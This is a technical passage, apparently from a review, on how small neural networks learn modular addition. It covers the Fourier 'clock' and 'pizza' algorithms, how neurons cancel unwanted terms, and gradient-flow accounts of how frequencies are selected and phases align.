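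In the four additional runs, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. The waves also vary in height; in the run with seed 2, the wave at frequency 44 is more than three times as high as the one at frequency 40. The finished circuit can't be used to predict which frequencies a run will select, or how many, because any set that separates the candidates well enough would work.

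The analysis also held for addition modulo 53 and 109, for two-layer networks, and for other amounts of training data, though the fit was sometimes much looser. For a model trained on 80% of all pairs, the researchers identified only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and the corresponding cosines explained just 64% of the variance in its logits. The model still answered more than 99.95% of unseen sums correctly. The study doesn't identify what accounts for the remaining 36% of the variance.

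The Fourier description also fits networks trained with dropout only loosely. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and here it replaced weight decay. These networks spread their embeddings over many frequencies, and at a dropout rate of 20% the cosines explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits. The researchers suspect that training was too short and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation. They therefore limit their general claim to models trained with weight decay. All of those that generalised used some variant of Fourier multiplication.

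A network with a spread-out spectrum may still use a circular algorithm. Researchers who first studied networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found that the embeddings used all the frequencies, and concluded that multiplication needs a different, less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they used the wrong transform. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 leaves the same remainder as 3⁸, so their product leaves the same remainder as 3¹², which is 2. If the numbers are arranged by exponent before the Fourier transform, the embedding of a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication becomes sparse, and its neurons fall into groups by frequency. The network adds exponents around a cycle of length 112. A Fourier spectrum is therefore informative only if the analyst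 has put the inputs in the order that the network uses.

### How complete the account is

Nanda and colleagues' model is not completely explained, although they describe it as fully reverse engineered and *The Discrete-Log Clock* repeats this for modular addition in general. In the model, 79 of the 512 neurons do not meet the 85% threshold, about 5% of the variance in the logits is unexplained, and the embedding contains a sixth frequency with no clear use. The ablations show that the model does at least as well with most of these unexplained parts removed, so they limit the description of the weights more than the explanation of the answers.

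*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) tested the account more formally. It translates between the network's activations and the quantities in the proposed algorithm, then checks whether the two agree at each step and when the steps are chained together. Nanda and colleagues had provided evidence only for separate steps, which left open whether small errors build up from one step to the next. The algorithm matched the network on every test input, so any errors that built up were too small to change an answer. This result puts the likely rate of disagreement below 0.034%.

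That result depends on a generous definition of agreement, which treats two sets of intermediate values as equal if they have the same effect on everything downstream. When the researchers instead rounded the values of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) to one decimal place, the match failed completely. This test is strict because there are ten such values per sum and errors of a few hundredths can change the rounding. Still, the failure means that the network only approximates the quantities in the algorithm.

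Fuentes and colleagues measured the error differently. They first confirmed that the released model solves all 12,769 sums and that the five key frequencies explain 96.9% of the variance in its logits, after subtracting each sum's average. They then moved one input continuously through the plane of its circle, including to points that correspond to no number, and tracked the MLP's output at the same frequency. With exact Fourier multiplication, a small circle of inputs would produce a small circle of outputs. The trained model typically produces an ellipse, with a long axis 1.9 to 2.6 times the short one depending on the frequency. In some regions it also turns a clockwise loop of inputs into an anticlockwise loop of outputs. These regions cover about 1% of the sampled positions at frequency 14 and 21% at frequency 42.

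Such distortion is compatible with the close fits that Nanda and colleagues report, because a curve with small errors in its values can have large errors in its slope. Adding a ripple one-tenth as high as the main wave and eight times as frequent changes the variance by only 1%, but the ripple's maximum slope is 80% of the main wave's. Training rewards correct answers at 113 positions per circle and does not directly constrain what happens between them. The distortion also seems to have little effect on the answers. Fuentes and colleagues compared it with the logit margin on 8,939 unseen sums and found correlations no stronger than 0.026. However, they tested a version saved partway through training, which solved only 51% of those sums, so the result is weaker evidence about the finished model.

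The most serious gap is in the explanation of the MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the original study describes the waves that enter and leave the neurons but doesn't explain how the neurons turn one into the other. The quadratic approximation of the ReLU explains why products appear, but not why the unwanted terms from hundreds of neurons cancel so thoroughly. Without such an explanation, the only way to know that the MLP works is to run it on every input, which in Yip and colleagues' view gives no understanding of its inner workings.

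They explained a close relative of the model, a transformer that adds modulo 59 and always attends equally to both numbers. At each frequency, its neurons have input phases spread almost evenly round the circle, and the phase of each neuron's output weights is twice its input phase. The sum of the neurons' outputs therefore approximates an integral over all phases, where each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. This integral is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The pattern also appeared in 150 other transformers of this kind. With fixed attention, however, the heads can't form products as heads 0 and 2 do in the model for addition modulo 113. Zhong and colleagues had classified networks of this kind as using a different algorithm.

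## Different ways to combine two waves

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention, while the other has fixed, equal attention weights, so its heads can only add the two numbers' vectors together. Both place the numbers on circles and answer correctly, but the researchers concluded that the networks add in different ways, which they named the clock and the pizza.

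### Multiplying through attention

Fourier multiplication is also called the clock. Ordinary attention can compute the products this method requires because the attention weights depend on both numbers. Heads 0 and 2 do this in the model for addition modulo 113.

The multiplied point always lies on the circle. Thursday plus five days and Friday plus four days land on the same point, so the score doesn't depend on how far apart a and b are.

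### Averaging and doubling the angle

An ordinary head's output is the plain average of the two vectors plus a term that contains the products. With equal attention weights, only the average is left. Its coordinates are:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The average therefore lies on a line at half the required angle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. This distance is close to 1 when the two points are near each other on the circle and 0 when they are opposite.

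For "five days after Thursday" at k = 1, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), which is 0.62 from the centre at 205.7°, half the summed angle of 411.4°. Monday plus one day also gives Tuesday, but its average is at 25.7°, on the opposite side of the centre. The averages for all sums that give Tuesday lie on the line through the centre at these two angles. The points closer to this line than to any other day's line form two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name "pizza" comes from. Doubling the angle brings the two slices together, because 25.7° doubles to Tuesday's angle, 51.4°, and 205.7° doubles to the same angle plus a full turn.

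Absolute values can approximately double an angle. For a point at angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| matches cos 2t at every multiple of 45° and never differs from it by more than 0.17. Rotating the axes by 45° gives a similar approximation of sin 2t. For Thursday plus five, this produces the point (0.29, 0.38), at 52.7°, which is close enough to pick Tuesday. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

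Trained networks spread the job over more neurons. In a network without attention, Zhong and colleagues wrote out the weights of the 44 neurons that serve one circle and found that the neurons' weighted sum closely follows a wave at twice the input angle. This happens because the ReLU of a cosine wave also contains a smaller wave at double the frequency. Output weights pick out that smaller wave if their phases are twice the input phases, as Yip and colleagues found.

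The length of the average stays in the final score for candidate c as a factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The table shows the factor for four sums that all come to Tuesday.

| Sum | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday + 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| Wednesday + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |
| Thursday + 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| Friday + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

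Numbers that are far apart on one circle are closer together on another. For Wednesday plus six, frequency 1 alone gives a margin of only 0.08, and all three frequencies together give 1.52.

Extra frequencies of this kind don't help with every sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other at every odd frequency, so their average is zero. The even frequencies still give a signal, but it is the same for the right answer, 8, as for 2. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs are still the most likely to give wrong answers.

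The constant-attention network had a remedy for this. Alongside its three main circles it had three more at twice their frequencies. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together, so their average has full length, and it already lies at angle w(a + b) without any absolute value. The network adds it to the scores with a minus sign:

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

This term helps most when a and b are opposite, where the main term is zero. When a = b, it lowers a score that was already high. If the extra term has 40% of the main term's height, the combined factor is 0.6 for equal numbers, 0.71 for numbers a quarter turn apart and 0.4 for opposite ones. Without the extra term, these values would be 1, 0.71 and 0. Yip and colleagues use these doubled frequencies to explain why the logits of supposed pizza networks look more like a clock's than the pizza formula predicts. However,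 removing the extra circles from Zhong and colleagues' finished network only lowered accuracy to 99.7%.

### Squaring neurons and cancelling the leftovers

The neurons are easiest to follow in a network that squares its inputs. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for such a network that solve modular addition, with no embedding and no attention. Each neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are its two input phases, and squares it:

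1 + ½ cos(2wa + 2φ) + ½ cos(2wb + 2ψ) + cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ)

The square contains a term in a + b and four terms that the network doesn't need. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ), so its output phase is the sum of its input phases. Multiplying the square's five terms by this weight gives nine terms.

| Part of the square | Contribution to the score of c |
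|---|---|
| cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) | **½ cos(w(a + b − c))** + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ) |
| cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ) | ½ cos(w(a − b − c) − 2ψ) + ½ cos(w(a − b + c) + 2φ) |
| ½ cos(2wa + 2φ) | ¼ cos(w(2a − c) + φ − ψ) + ¼ cos(w(2a + c) + 3φ + ψ) |
| ½ cos(2wb + 2ψ) | ¼ cos(w(2b − c) − φ + ψ) + ¼ cos(w(2b + c) + φ + 3ψ) |
| 1 | cos(wc + φ + ψ) |

Only the bold term contains neither φ nor ψ. It is the same in every neuron, so it grows as the network adds up its neurons. The other eight terms have phases that vary between neurons, so they can cancel.

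Nine neurons per frequency are enough to cancel the unwanted terms exactly. They cover all nine combinations of φ and ψ, where each angle is 0°, 120° or 240°. Three equal waves a third of a turn apart add up to zero, so only 4.5 cos(w(a + b − c)) remains. With all three weekday frequencies, 27 squaring neurons could add days of the week without error.

Gromov instead drew the phases at random, subject to the rule for the output phase. The wanted term grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the unwanted terms grow roughly with the square root of that number, so a wide enough network is accurate. Networks trained by gradient descent also had periodic weights, and their output phases were close to the sum of their input phases. They reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the random design because training can adjust individual phases to cancel the unwanted terms better.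 In Gromov's experiments, the same weights also worked with ReLU and several other nonlinear functions at greater widths, but he did not prove this. As restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), Morwani and colleagues' maximum-margin theorem requires the phases in every neuron to follow the same rule.

The cancellation depends on φ and ψ varying independently. A network that adds the two embeddings before its neurons see them can't arrange this, since both numbers pass through the same weights and φ always equals ψ. The terms in 2a − c and 2b − c then lose their phases as well, and no choice of neurons removes them. They are the false peaks at 2a and 2b in the network that He and colleagues analysed. They also turn out to be the pizza's shrinking average in another form:

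½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c))

Adding two waves and then squaring the sum gives the pizza algorithm with its length factor squared. If the phases are independent, the same squaring neurons produce a score without that factor, as in the clock algorithm, even though the network has no attention.

### Zhong and colleagues' measurements at p = 59

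Zhong and colleagues use two measures to distinguish the clock from the pizza. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and to small changes in the embedding of b. Each response is a vector, called a gradient, and the measure is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If a network adds the embeddings before doing anything else, the gradients are identical. If it performs exact multiplication on a circle, the angle between them is w(a − b), so the cosine averages zero over all pairs.

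Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It equals the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over the differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
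| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The constant-attention network's architecture almost guarantees high symmetricity, so we can infer little about its neurons from its high score. The supposed clock's symmetricity is 33.4%, well above the zero that exact multiplication would give, which suggests that it also makes some use of the average.

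The researchers got stronger evidence by keeping only one circle in the embedding. The constant-attention network's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. After this change, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Because the formulas share a factor, the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in an exact pizza, so the 75% is not a sign of a partial clock.

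To see what lies between the two networks, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

*The Clock and the Pizza* reports results from many one-layer transformers trained at random values of the attention rate α. The measures mostly indicated pizzas at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition that came at a higher rate in wider models. The paper's explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while attention still contributes only a single number for each pair of positions. Models with ordinary, fully learned attention can also be pizzas. After several tries at a width of 1,024, one such model had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a pizza by both measures. The paper also suggests that models near the transition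 use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They call the groups of neighbouring numbers on each circle approximate cosets, and the answer is the number that all the groups share.

The frequency counts described earlier and the neurons both support this. The researchers examined transformers with constant or learned attention, and networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency. The researchers could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy in most of the training settings they tried. In the later layers of transformers, they also had to include waves in a + b in the fit.

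This description fits both the clock and the pizza because both score candidates with waves at a few frequencies. It shows that the two are related, but only at a general level where they never differed. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits may compute the features, and compare their algorithm to a general search method that programmers can implement with different data structures.

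Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the circuits are the same too. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that the neurons' inputs form over all pairs of numbers. A clock should give a circle, because every pair with the same sum lands on the same point of the rim. They found a filled disc instead, the shape of the pizza's averages, even in a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Only networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, gave a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which has a separate circle for each number. Since the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, the researchers count these networks as part of the same family.

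They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, constant and learned attention were 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the side-by-side networks. Zhong and colleagues' two measures gave overlapping values for constant and learned attention.

The same study also found that constant and learned attention were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, a difference labeled very strong in its table. The theorem that rules out the clock assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which excludes products. But some neurons in the learned-attention networks also received a wave in a + b, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity.

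A weak product term could still decide the answer for opposite pairs, where the average is nearly zero, while adding little to the total variance. This would reconcile the disc with Zhong and colleagues' finding that the ordinary transformer stayed accurate at every distance when they restricted it to a single circle. On this reading, learned attention adds a correction to the pizza algorithm, and the two named algorithms are the ends of a range.

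Whether that counts as one algorithm depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent only if every network that fits one also fits the other. Intersecting approximate cosets passes this test trivially because it is a single explanation that covers both networks. "Multiply in the attention layer" and "average, then double the angle" fail it because a network with constant attention can follow only the second recipe. Sun and Toneva's experiments suggest that explanations can also be more or less closely related. They built networks that check whether a list contains each number exactly once. On their measure of similarity, networks that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and sorting networks scored 0.01 against counting networks.

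Researchers have not settled on one usage of the terms "clock" and "pizza". *The Discrete-Log Clock* presents the two as separate algorithms but, in the same passage, credits later work with unifying them.

Two networks differ in practice if the same intervention makes them fail on different sums. A difference in how they handle opposite pairs on an isolated circle meets that standard, but different frequencies or shifted phases do not. A network that adds without using waves would be a much clearer exception, and Zhong and colleagues may have trained some. Only 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met their strict criterion for circular embeddings. Their comparison of clocks and pizzas covers only the networks that met it. Some of the others have embeddings that trace Lissajous-like curves, which appear when waves of different frequencies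 are plotted against each other, so these networks may still be Fourier circuits. Others have embeddings that lie roughly along a line, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those networks add.

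## How gradient descent picks frequencies and aligns phases

When Gromov wrote down weights for modular addition, he set each neuron's output phase to the sum of its two input phases so that the unwanted terms would cancel. Gradient descent arrives at the same rule from random weights. He et al. explain how this happens in a two-layer network (one layer of neurons and a set of output weights). For most of their analysis, they train on every pair of numbers, which leaves no unseen sums to generalise to. This lets them study how the circuit forms separately from the delayed generalisation that can occur when researchers hold some sums back.

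The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. A neuron therefore has one input weight for each number, which it uses for both a and b, and one output weight for each candidate answer. In the version the theory covers, the neuron adds its input weights for a and b, squares the total, and multiplies its output weights by the result. The theory treats training as gradient flow, gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

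### Random weights as a mixture of waves

A neuron in a weekday network starts with seven random input weights and seven random output weights. The discrete Fourier transform turns each list into a constant and three waves, one per frequency. The neuron therefore starts with an input wave and an output wave at each frequency, all with random heights and phases. After training, only the waves at one frequency have appreciable height.

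Small starting weights make this process much easier to analyse. They keep all the logits close to zero at first, so the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. While this holds, the error that gradient descent corrects barely depends on the neurons' outputs, so each neuron can be studied separately.

The frequencies within a neuron also develop separately. One wave's influence on another is a sum of products over all pairs of numbers, and these products cancel when the waves have different frequencies. They cancel exactly only if no pair is missing, which is another reason to start with the full table.

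### How the phases align

At one frequency, with w = 2πk/p as before, the neuron's input wave has height g and phase φ, and its output wave has height h and phase χ. The neuron uses the same input weights for both numbers, so its two input phases are equal and Gromov's rule becomes χ = 2φ.

For the pair a and b, the neuron squares g cos(wa + φ) + g cos(wb + φ). The square contains the term g² cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Gradient descent raises the output weight for candidate c if the neuron is more active than average on the sums that come to c, and lowers it if the neuron is less active. Adding up over those sums gives:

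change in the output weight for c ∝ g² cos(wc + 2φ)

Each training step adds a small wave with phase 2φ to the output weights. If the existing wave has a different phase χ, the combined wave has a phase between the two, so χ moves towards 2φ. The input weights also gain a wave, with phase χ − φ and height proportional to gh. When χ = 2φ, this phase equals φ, so both added waves have the same phases as the existing ones and the phases stop changing.

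The misalignment D = 2φ − χ measures how far the phases are from this state. He and colleagues derive these equations for the early part of training:

rate of change of g = 2p · g · h · cos D

rate of change of h = p · g² · cos D

rate of change of D = −p · (4h + g²/h) · sin D

Under the third equation, D moves towards zero from either side. The phases also stop moving when D is exactly 180°, but any deviation from that angle grows. Under the first two equations, both waves grow if D is less than 90° and shrink if it is more. Better alignment makes the waves grow faster, and their greater height then speeds up alignment.

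The equations also keep g²h sin D constant, so the misalignment D can fall towards zero only if the waves grow, though they don't have to grow much. If both waves start at the same height with D at 90°, then by the time D is below 6°, g²h is ten times its starting value, but the output wave is only about 80% taller. The phases therefore align while the weights are still small and the equations still apply.

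### Two frequencies in one neuron

For example, suppose a neuron has two frequencies whose waves all start at height 1. At frequency 1, the input phase is 50° and the output phase is 70°, so D = 2 × 50° − 70° = 30°. At frequency 2, the input phase is 80° and the output phase is 70°, so D = 90°. One unit of time is 1/p divided by the actual starting height, so smaller weights take longer to go through the same stages. Solving the equations gives the following heights for the output waves.

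| Time | Height, frequency 1 | D, frequency 1 | Height, frequency 2 | D, frequency 2 | Ratio of heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30° | 1.00 | 90° | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 9.5° | 1.11 | 38.6° | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.5° | 1.54 | 10.1° | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 0.3° | 2.06 | 3.7° | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 14.1 | 0.0° | 3.32 | 0.8° | 4.3 |

Both frequencies align almost completely, but frequency 1 aligns earlier and then grows faster. A frequency's effect on the logits is proportional to g²h, which at time 0.6 is about 80 times as large for frequency 1 as for frequency 2.

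If the equations held forever, the amplitude of frequency 1 would become infinite at time 0.635 and that of frequency 2 at time 0.753. In a real network, growth slows once the neurons produce useful answers and the error shrinks. By then the difference between the two amplitudes is already large.

A taller starting wave can make up for poor alignment. If both waves at frequency 2 started 30% taller, that frequency would go through the same stages 30% faster and reach its limit at 0.58, before frequency 1. If a frequency starts with D at 150°, its output wave first shrinks to 0.88 of its starting height, and the frequency doesn't reach its limit until 1.23.

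He and colleagues call this competition a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron keeps. They prove that if all waves start at the same height, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment stays ahead throughout training and comes to dominate the others, with a probability that approaches 1 for long cycles. They show the effect of starting height by experiment. After equal amounts of training from many different starting points, waves that began taller and better aligned ended up taller.

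The assumption of equal heights matters more on long cycles. At p = 113 a neuron has 56 frequencies, and with random phases the two smallest misalignments average about 3° and 6°. Two frequencies this well aligned grow almost identically. In the equations above, the better-aligned one becomes twice as tall as the other only after growing more than a thousandfold. A 1% difference in starting height would have a much larger effect than this difference in phase, and the heights of random waves typically differ by tens of percent. On long cycles, starting height therefore probably decides most competitions between well-aligned frequencies.

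### Why neurons settle on different frequencies and phases

No frequency has a built-in advantage in this network, because one-hot vectors contain every frequency equally and the equations depend on p but not on the frequency k. Each neuron starts with its own random waves, so every frequency is equally likely to become dominant in it. With enough neurons, each frequency becomes dominant in at least some of them.

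The main experiment by He and colleagues used 512 neurons and p = 23, which has 11 distinct frequencies. If each neuron were equally likely to settle on any frequency, each frequency would get about 47 neurons on average. In the trained network, each neuron's weights closely followed a wave of a single frequency, and the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. The output phases were twice the input phases, as the theory requires.

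The phases of the neurons within each frequency group were spread almost evenly around the circle. The equations explain this too, because the amount a neuron's input phase turns during alignment depends on the misalignment and the heights, not on the input phase itself. Phases that start out evenly spread therefore stay evenly spread, which He et al. prove in the limit of infinitely many neurons. The finished circuit needs this even spread to cancel its unwanted terms, and the process produces it without requiring the neurons to coordinate.

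This experiment differed from the theory in using ReLU instead of squaring and in training with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and adds weight decay. To find out which part of the ReLU mattered, the researchers replaced it in the trained network without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, when the neurons cubed their input or left it unchanged. A ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. When the phases are evenly spread, the input terms cancel across neurons, so the network relies on the absolute value, which, like the square, is the same for x and −x.

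Squaring neurons are easier to analyse but harder to train. Doubling a squaring neuron's weights doubles its relative growth rate, so the few neurons with the best starting phases outgrow the rest and dominate the output. A ReLU neuron's relative growth rate doesn't depend on the size of its weights in this way, at least while they are small. In experiments by He and colleagues, the ReLU neurons ended up with nearly equal weights.

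The mathematical result for ReLU is narrower, because it only covers a neuron that already holds a single frequency k. It shows that training mostly preserves that frequency but adds small waves at its multiples. On long cycles, the push towards 2k in the output weights is one fifth of the push towards k, and the push towards 3k is about one twelfth. This explains why a ReLU neuron stays close to one frequency, but it does not prove that one frequency will take over a neuron that starts with all of them.

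### Deriving the waves from the training data

He and colleagues write the weights as waves because earlier studies had found waves in trained networks. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ask in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* whether one could derive the same description from the training data alone.

If the first number is a = 2, the full addition table matches each second number b with the answer b + 2, which is a shift of two steps around the cycle. Each other first number gives a shift by a different amount. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so the shifts never mix frequencies. (In linear algebra terms, the waves are the common eigenvectors of all the shifts.) While the weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through these shifts. The frequencies therefore develop separately, as He and colleagues had found by starting from the waves.

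Wang and colleagues give each neuron separate input weights for a and b. They recover Gromov's general rule, with the output phase approaching the sum of the two input phases.

Their derivation also shows why the neurons must do something like squaring. In the full table, every answer is equally common for any given first number, so knowing only that number doesn't help predict the answer. The gradient terms from the linear part of the neurons' response therefore vanish, and the main remaining term comes from the squared part. In experiments at p = 113, networks with a purely linear response hardly learned even their training examples. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function with no squared part near zero, generalised poorly. Squaring and ReLU both worked well with suitable weight decay.

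Weight decay sets a threshold that a wave must pass to grow. A wave's relative growth rate is proportional to its height, while weight decay shrinks all waves at the same relative rate, so a wave that is too small or too badly aligned shrinks away before it can start to grow. In a network of 2,000 neurons, Wang and colleagues saw the weights of most neurons shrink towards zero. The weights of a few neurons grew, and these were concentrated on single frequencies. The network was trained on 80% of all pairs, and a tenth of those pairs had random answers, so this experiment is not a clean test of the full-table theory.

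A smaller experiment did use the full table. The researchers trained a network with 50 neurons to add modulo 7, using GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They also ran their simplified equations from the same starting weights to predict each neuron's final frequency. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those neurons. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be right about a third of the time. This is direct evidence that starting weights determine the outcome in a network that doesn't square its inputs, though the experiment used a very short cycle and plain gradient descent.

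The method also applies to XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, it predicts that neurons will concentrate on single Hadamard patterns, which resemble waves but take only two values, one positive and one negative. In a trained network, the neurons that grew did concentrate on single patterns. The researchers don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

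### What happens after the first frequency grows

The equations for single neurons cover only the beginning of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) follows training further, for two-layer networks that start with very small weights and train on squared error.

At the start, all neurons are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output noticeably. Each dormant neuron turns towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error. Kunin and colleagues measure this match with a quantity called utility. The neuron's weights grow by only a modest factor before its direction settles, so they are still tiny at that point.

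Eventually one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output. It and any neurons that are already active then adjust together until the loss stops falling. The dormant neurons then continue from where they were, now responding to the remaining error. As a result, the loss falls in steps, staying flat for long stretches while dormant neurons turn and dropping suddenly when one becomes active.

This account predicts that squaring networks trained on modular addition learn frequencies in decreasing order of the size of their Fourier coefficients in the vectors that encode the numbers. One-hot vectors have equal coefficients at every frequency, so for them the starting weights would have to determine the order.

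The account also suggests another reason neurons end up with different frequencies. Once the active neurons have fitted one frequency well, little of it remains in the error, so a dormant neuron that learned it again would barely reduce the loss. He and colleagues attribute the variety entirely to independent random starts. The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different stages of training. If all neurons align while the weights are tiny, random starts alone will spread them over the frequencies, but a neuron that is still dormant after the first drop in the loss will respond to a changed error.

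Kunin and colleagues prove that their two-phase procedure matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights and there is no nonlinear function. The match becomes exact as the starting weights approach zero. There is still no general proof for other networks, including those that learn modular addition.

*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) analyses the training path with a different mathematical method. It studies tensor factorisation, which means writing a block of numbers as a sum of simple products. For modular addition, the block has one entry for each combination of a, b and c. The entry is 1 if c is the right answer to a + b and 0 otherwise. The weekday block has 343 entries, of which 49 are 1.

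A neuron that multiplies one weight for a by one weight for b contributes the product u(a) · v(b) · w(c) to this block, where w(c) is its output weight. Fitting the block by gradient flow is therefore the same as training a network of such neurons on squared error, so explicit solutions to the factorisation problem would also describe the network's training.

Neurons that multiply make the task easier than it is for a ReLU network, because they directly compute the products that a ReLU network has to build from sums, which is the hard part of the MLP's job. The wave cos(w(a + b − c)) expands into four products of a wave in a, a wave in b and a wave in c, with no unwanted terms to cancel. Thirteen multiplying neurons, four for each weekday frequency and one for the constant, can reproduce the weekday block exactly.

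### Where training ends

Morwani and colleagues proved that the widest margin requires Fourier features. These features are therefore the best solution by a natural standard and need not be an accident of a particular training run. The theorem concerns only the finished network, so it does not show that gradient descent reaches that solution from random weights.

The theorem compares networks whose weights have the same total size. Morwani and colleagues measure this size by taking the length of each neuron's weight vector and adding up the cubes of these lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. The cube suits squaring neurons, because doubling all the weights of such a neuron multiplies its output by eight. Many small neurons can then produce as much output as one large neuron with the same total size. With a penalty on squares, one large neuron would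 produce that output with a smaller penalty, and the best network could look different.

He and colleagues found a link between this endpoint and the start of training. Early on, while the logits are close to zero, lowering the usual loss is almost the same as raising the average margin, the score of the right answer minus the mean score of all the candidates. But raising the average margin is not the same as maximising the smallest one, and the approximation stops working once the network becomes confident, so the link doesn't explain how training gets from its start to this endpoint.

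| Analysis | Neurons | Part of training | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Squaring | Start | Phases align, and with equal heights the best-aligned frequency takes over a neuron |
| Wang and colleagues | Any smooth function with a squared part | Start | The data separate the frequencies, and the phases of the dominant one align |
| Kunin and colleagues | Several kinds, including squaring | Whole path | The two-phase procedure matches gradient flow in diagonal linear networks |
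| *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* | Multiplying | Path | Learning modular addition can be written as a tensor factorisation problem |
| Morwani and colleagues | Squaring | End | The widest margin requires Fourier features |

### From two-layer networks to a transformer

A transformer differs from these networks in ways that could change the competition. It learns an embedding, it moves information with attention, and researchers usually train it with AdamW on part of the table.

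AdamW weakens the assumption that frequencies develop separately. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient has recently been. In the extreme case, every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction depends on the gradient. A cosine-shaped gradient at frequency k would then change the weights by a square wave, which also contains waves at 3k, 5k and higher odd multiples. Equal steps would also remove much of the advantage that a taller wave has under plain gradient descent. Single frequencies and aligned phases still appeared in He and colleagues' AdamW experiment at p = 23, which shows that the outcome can occur with AdamW but is weaker evidence that the same competition produced it.

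Yip and colleagues found doubled output phases in transformers with constant attention. This also fits the theory, since gradient flow produces the same rule when both numbers share the same input weights. But they measured the networks only after training, and other processes could lead to the same phases.

Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, studied how the embedding forms. He trained a simplified transformer with constant attention, 32 ReLU neurons and a two-dimensional embedding to add modulo 17, using 80% of the distinct pairs and Adam with AdamW's form of weight decay. Two dimensions leave room for only one circle. He trained 100 networks at each of four levels of weight decay, and between 0 and 18 formed circles at each level. Many of the others arranged the numbers in grids, some with irregularities. The networks that formed circles averaged between 60% and 77% accuracy on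 unseen pairs, compared with 18% to 52% for the rest.

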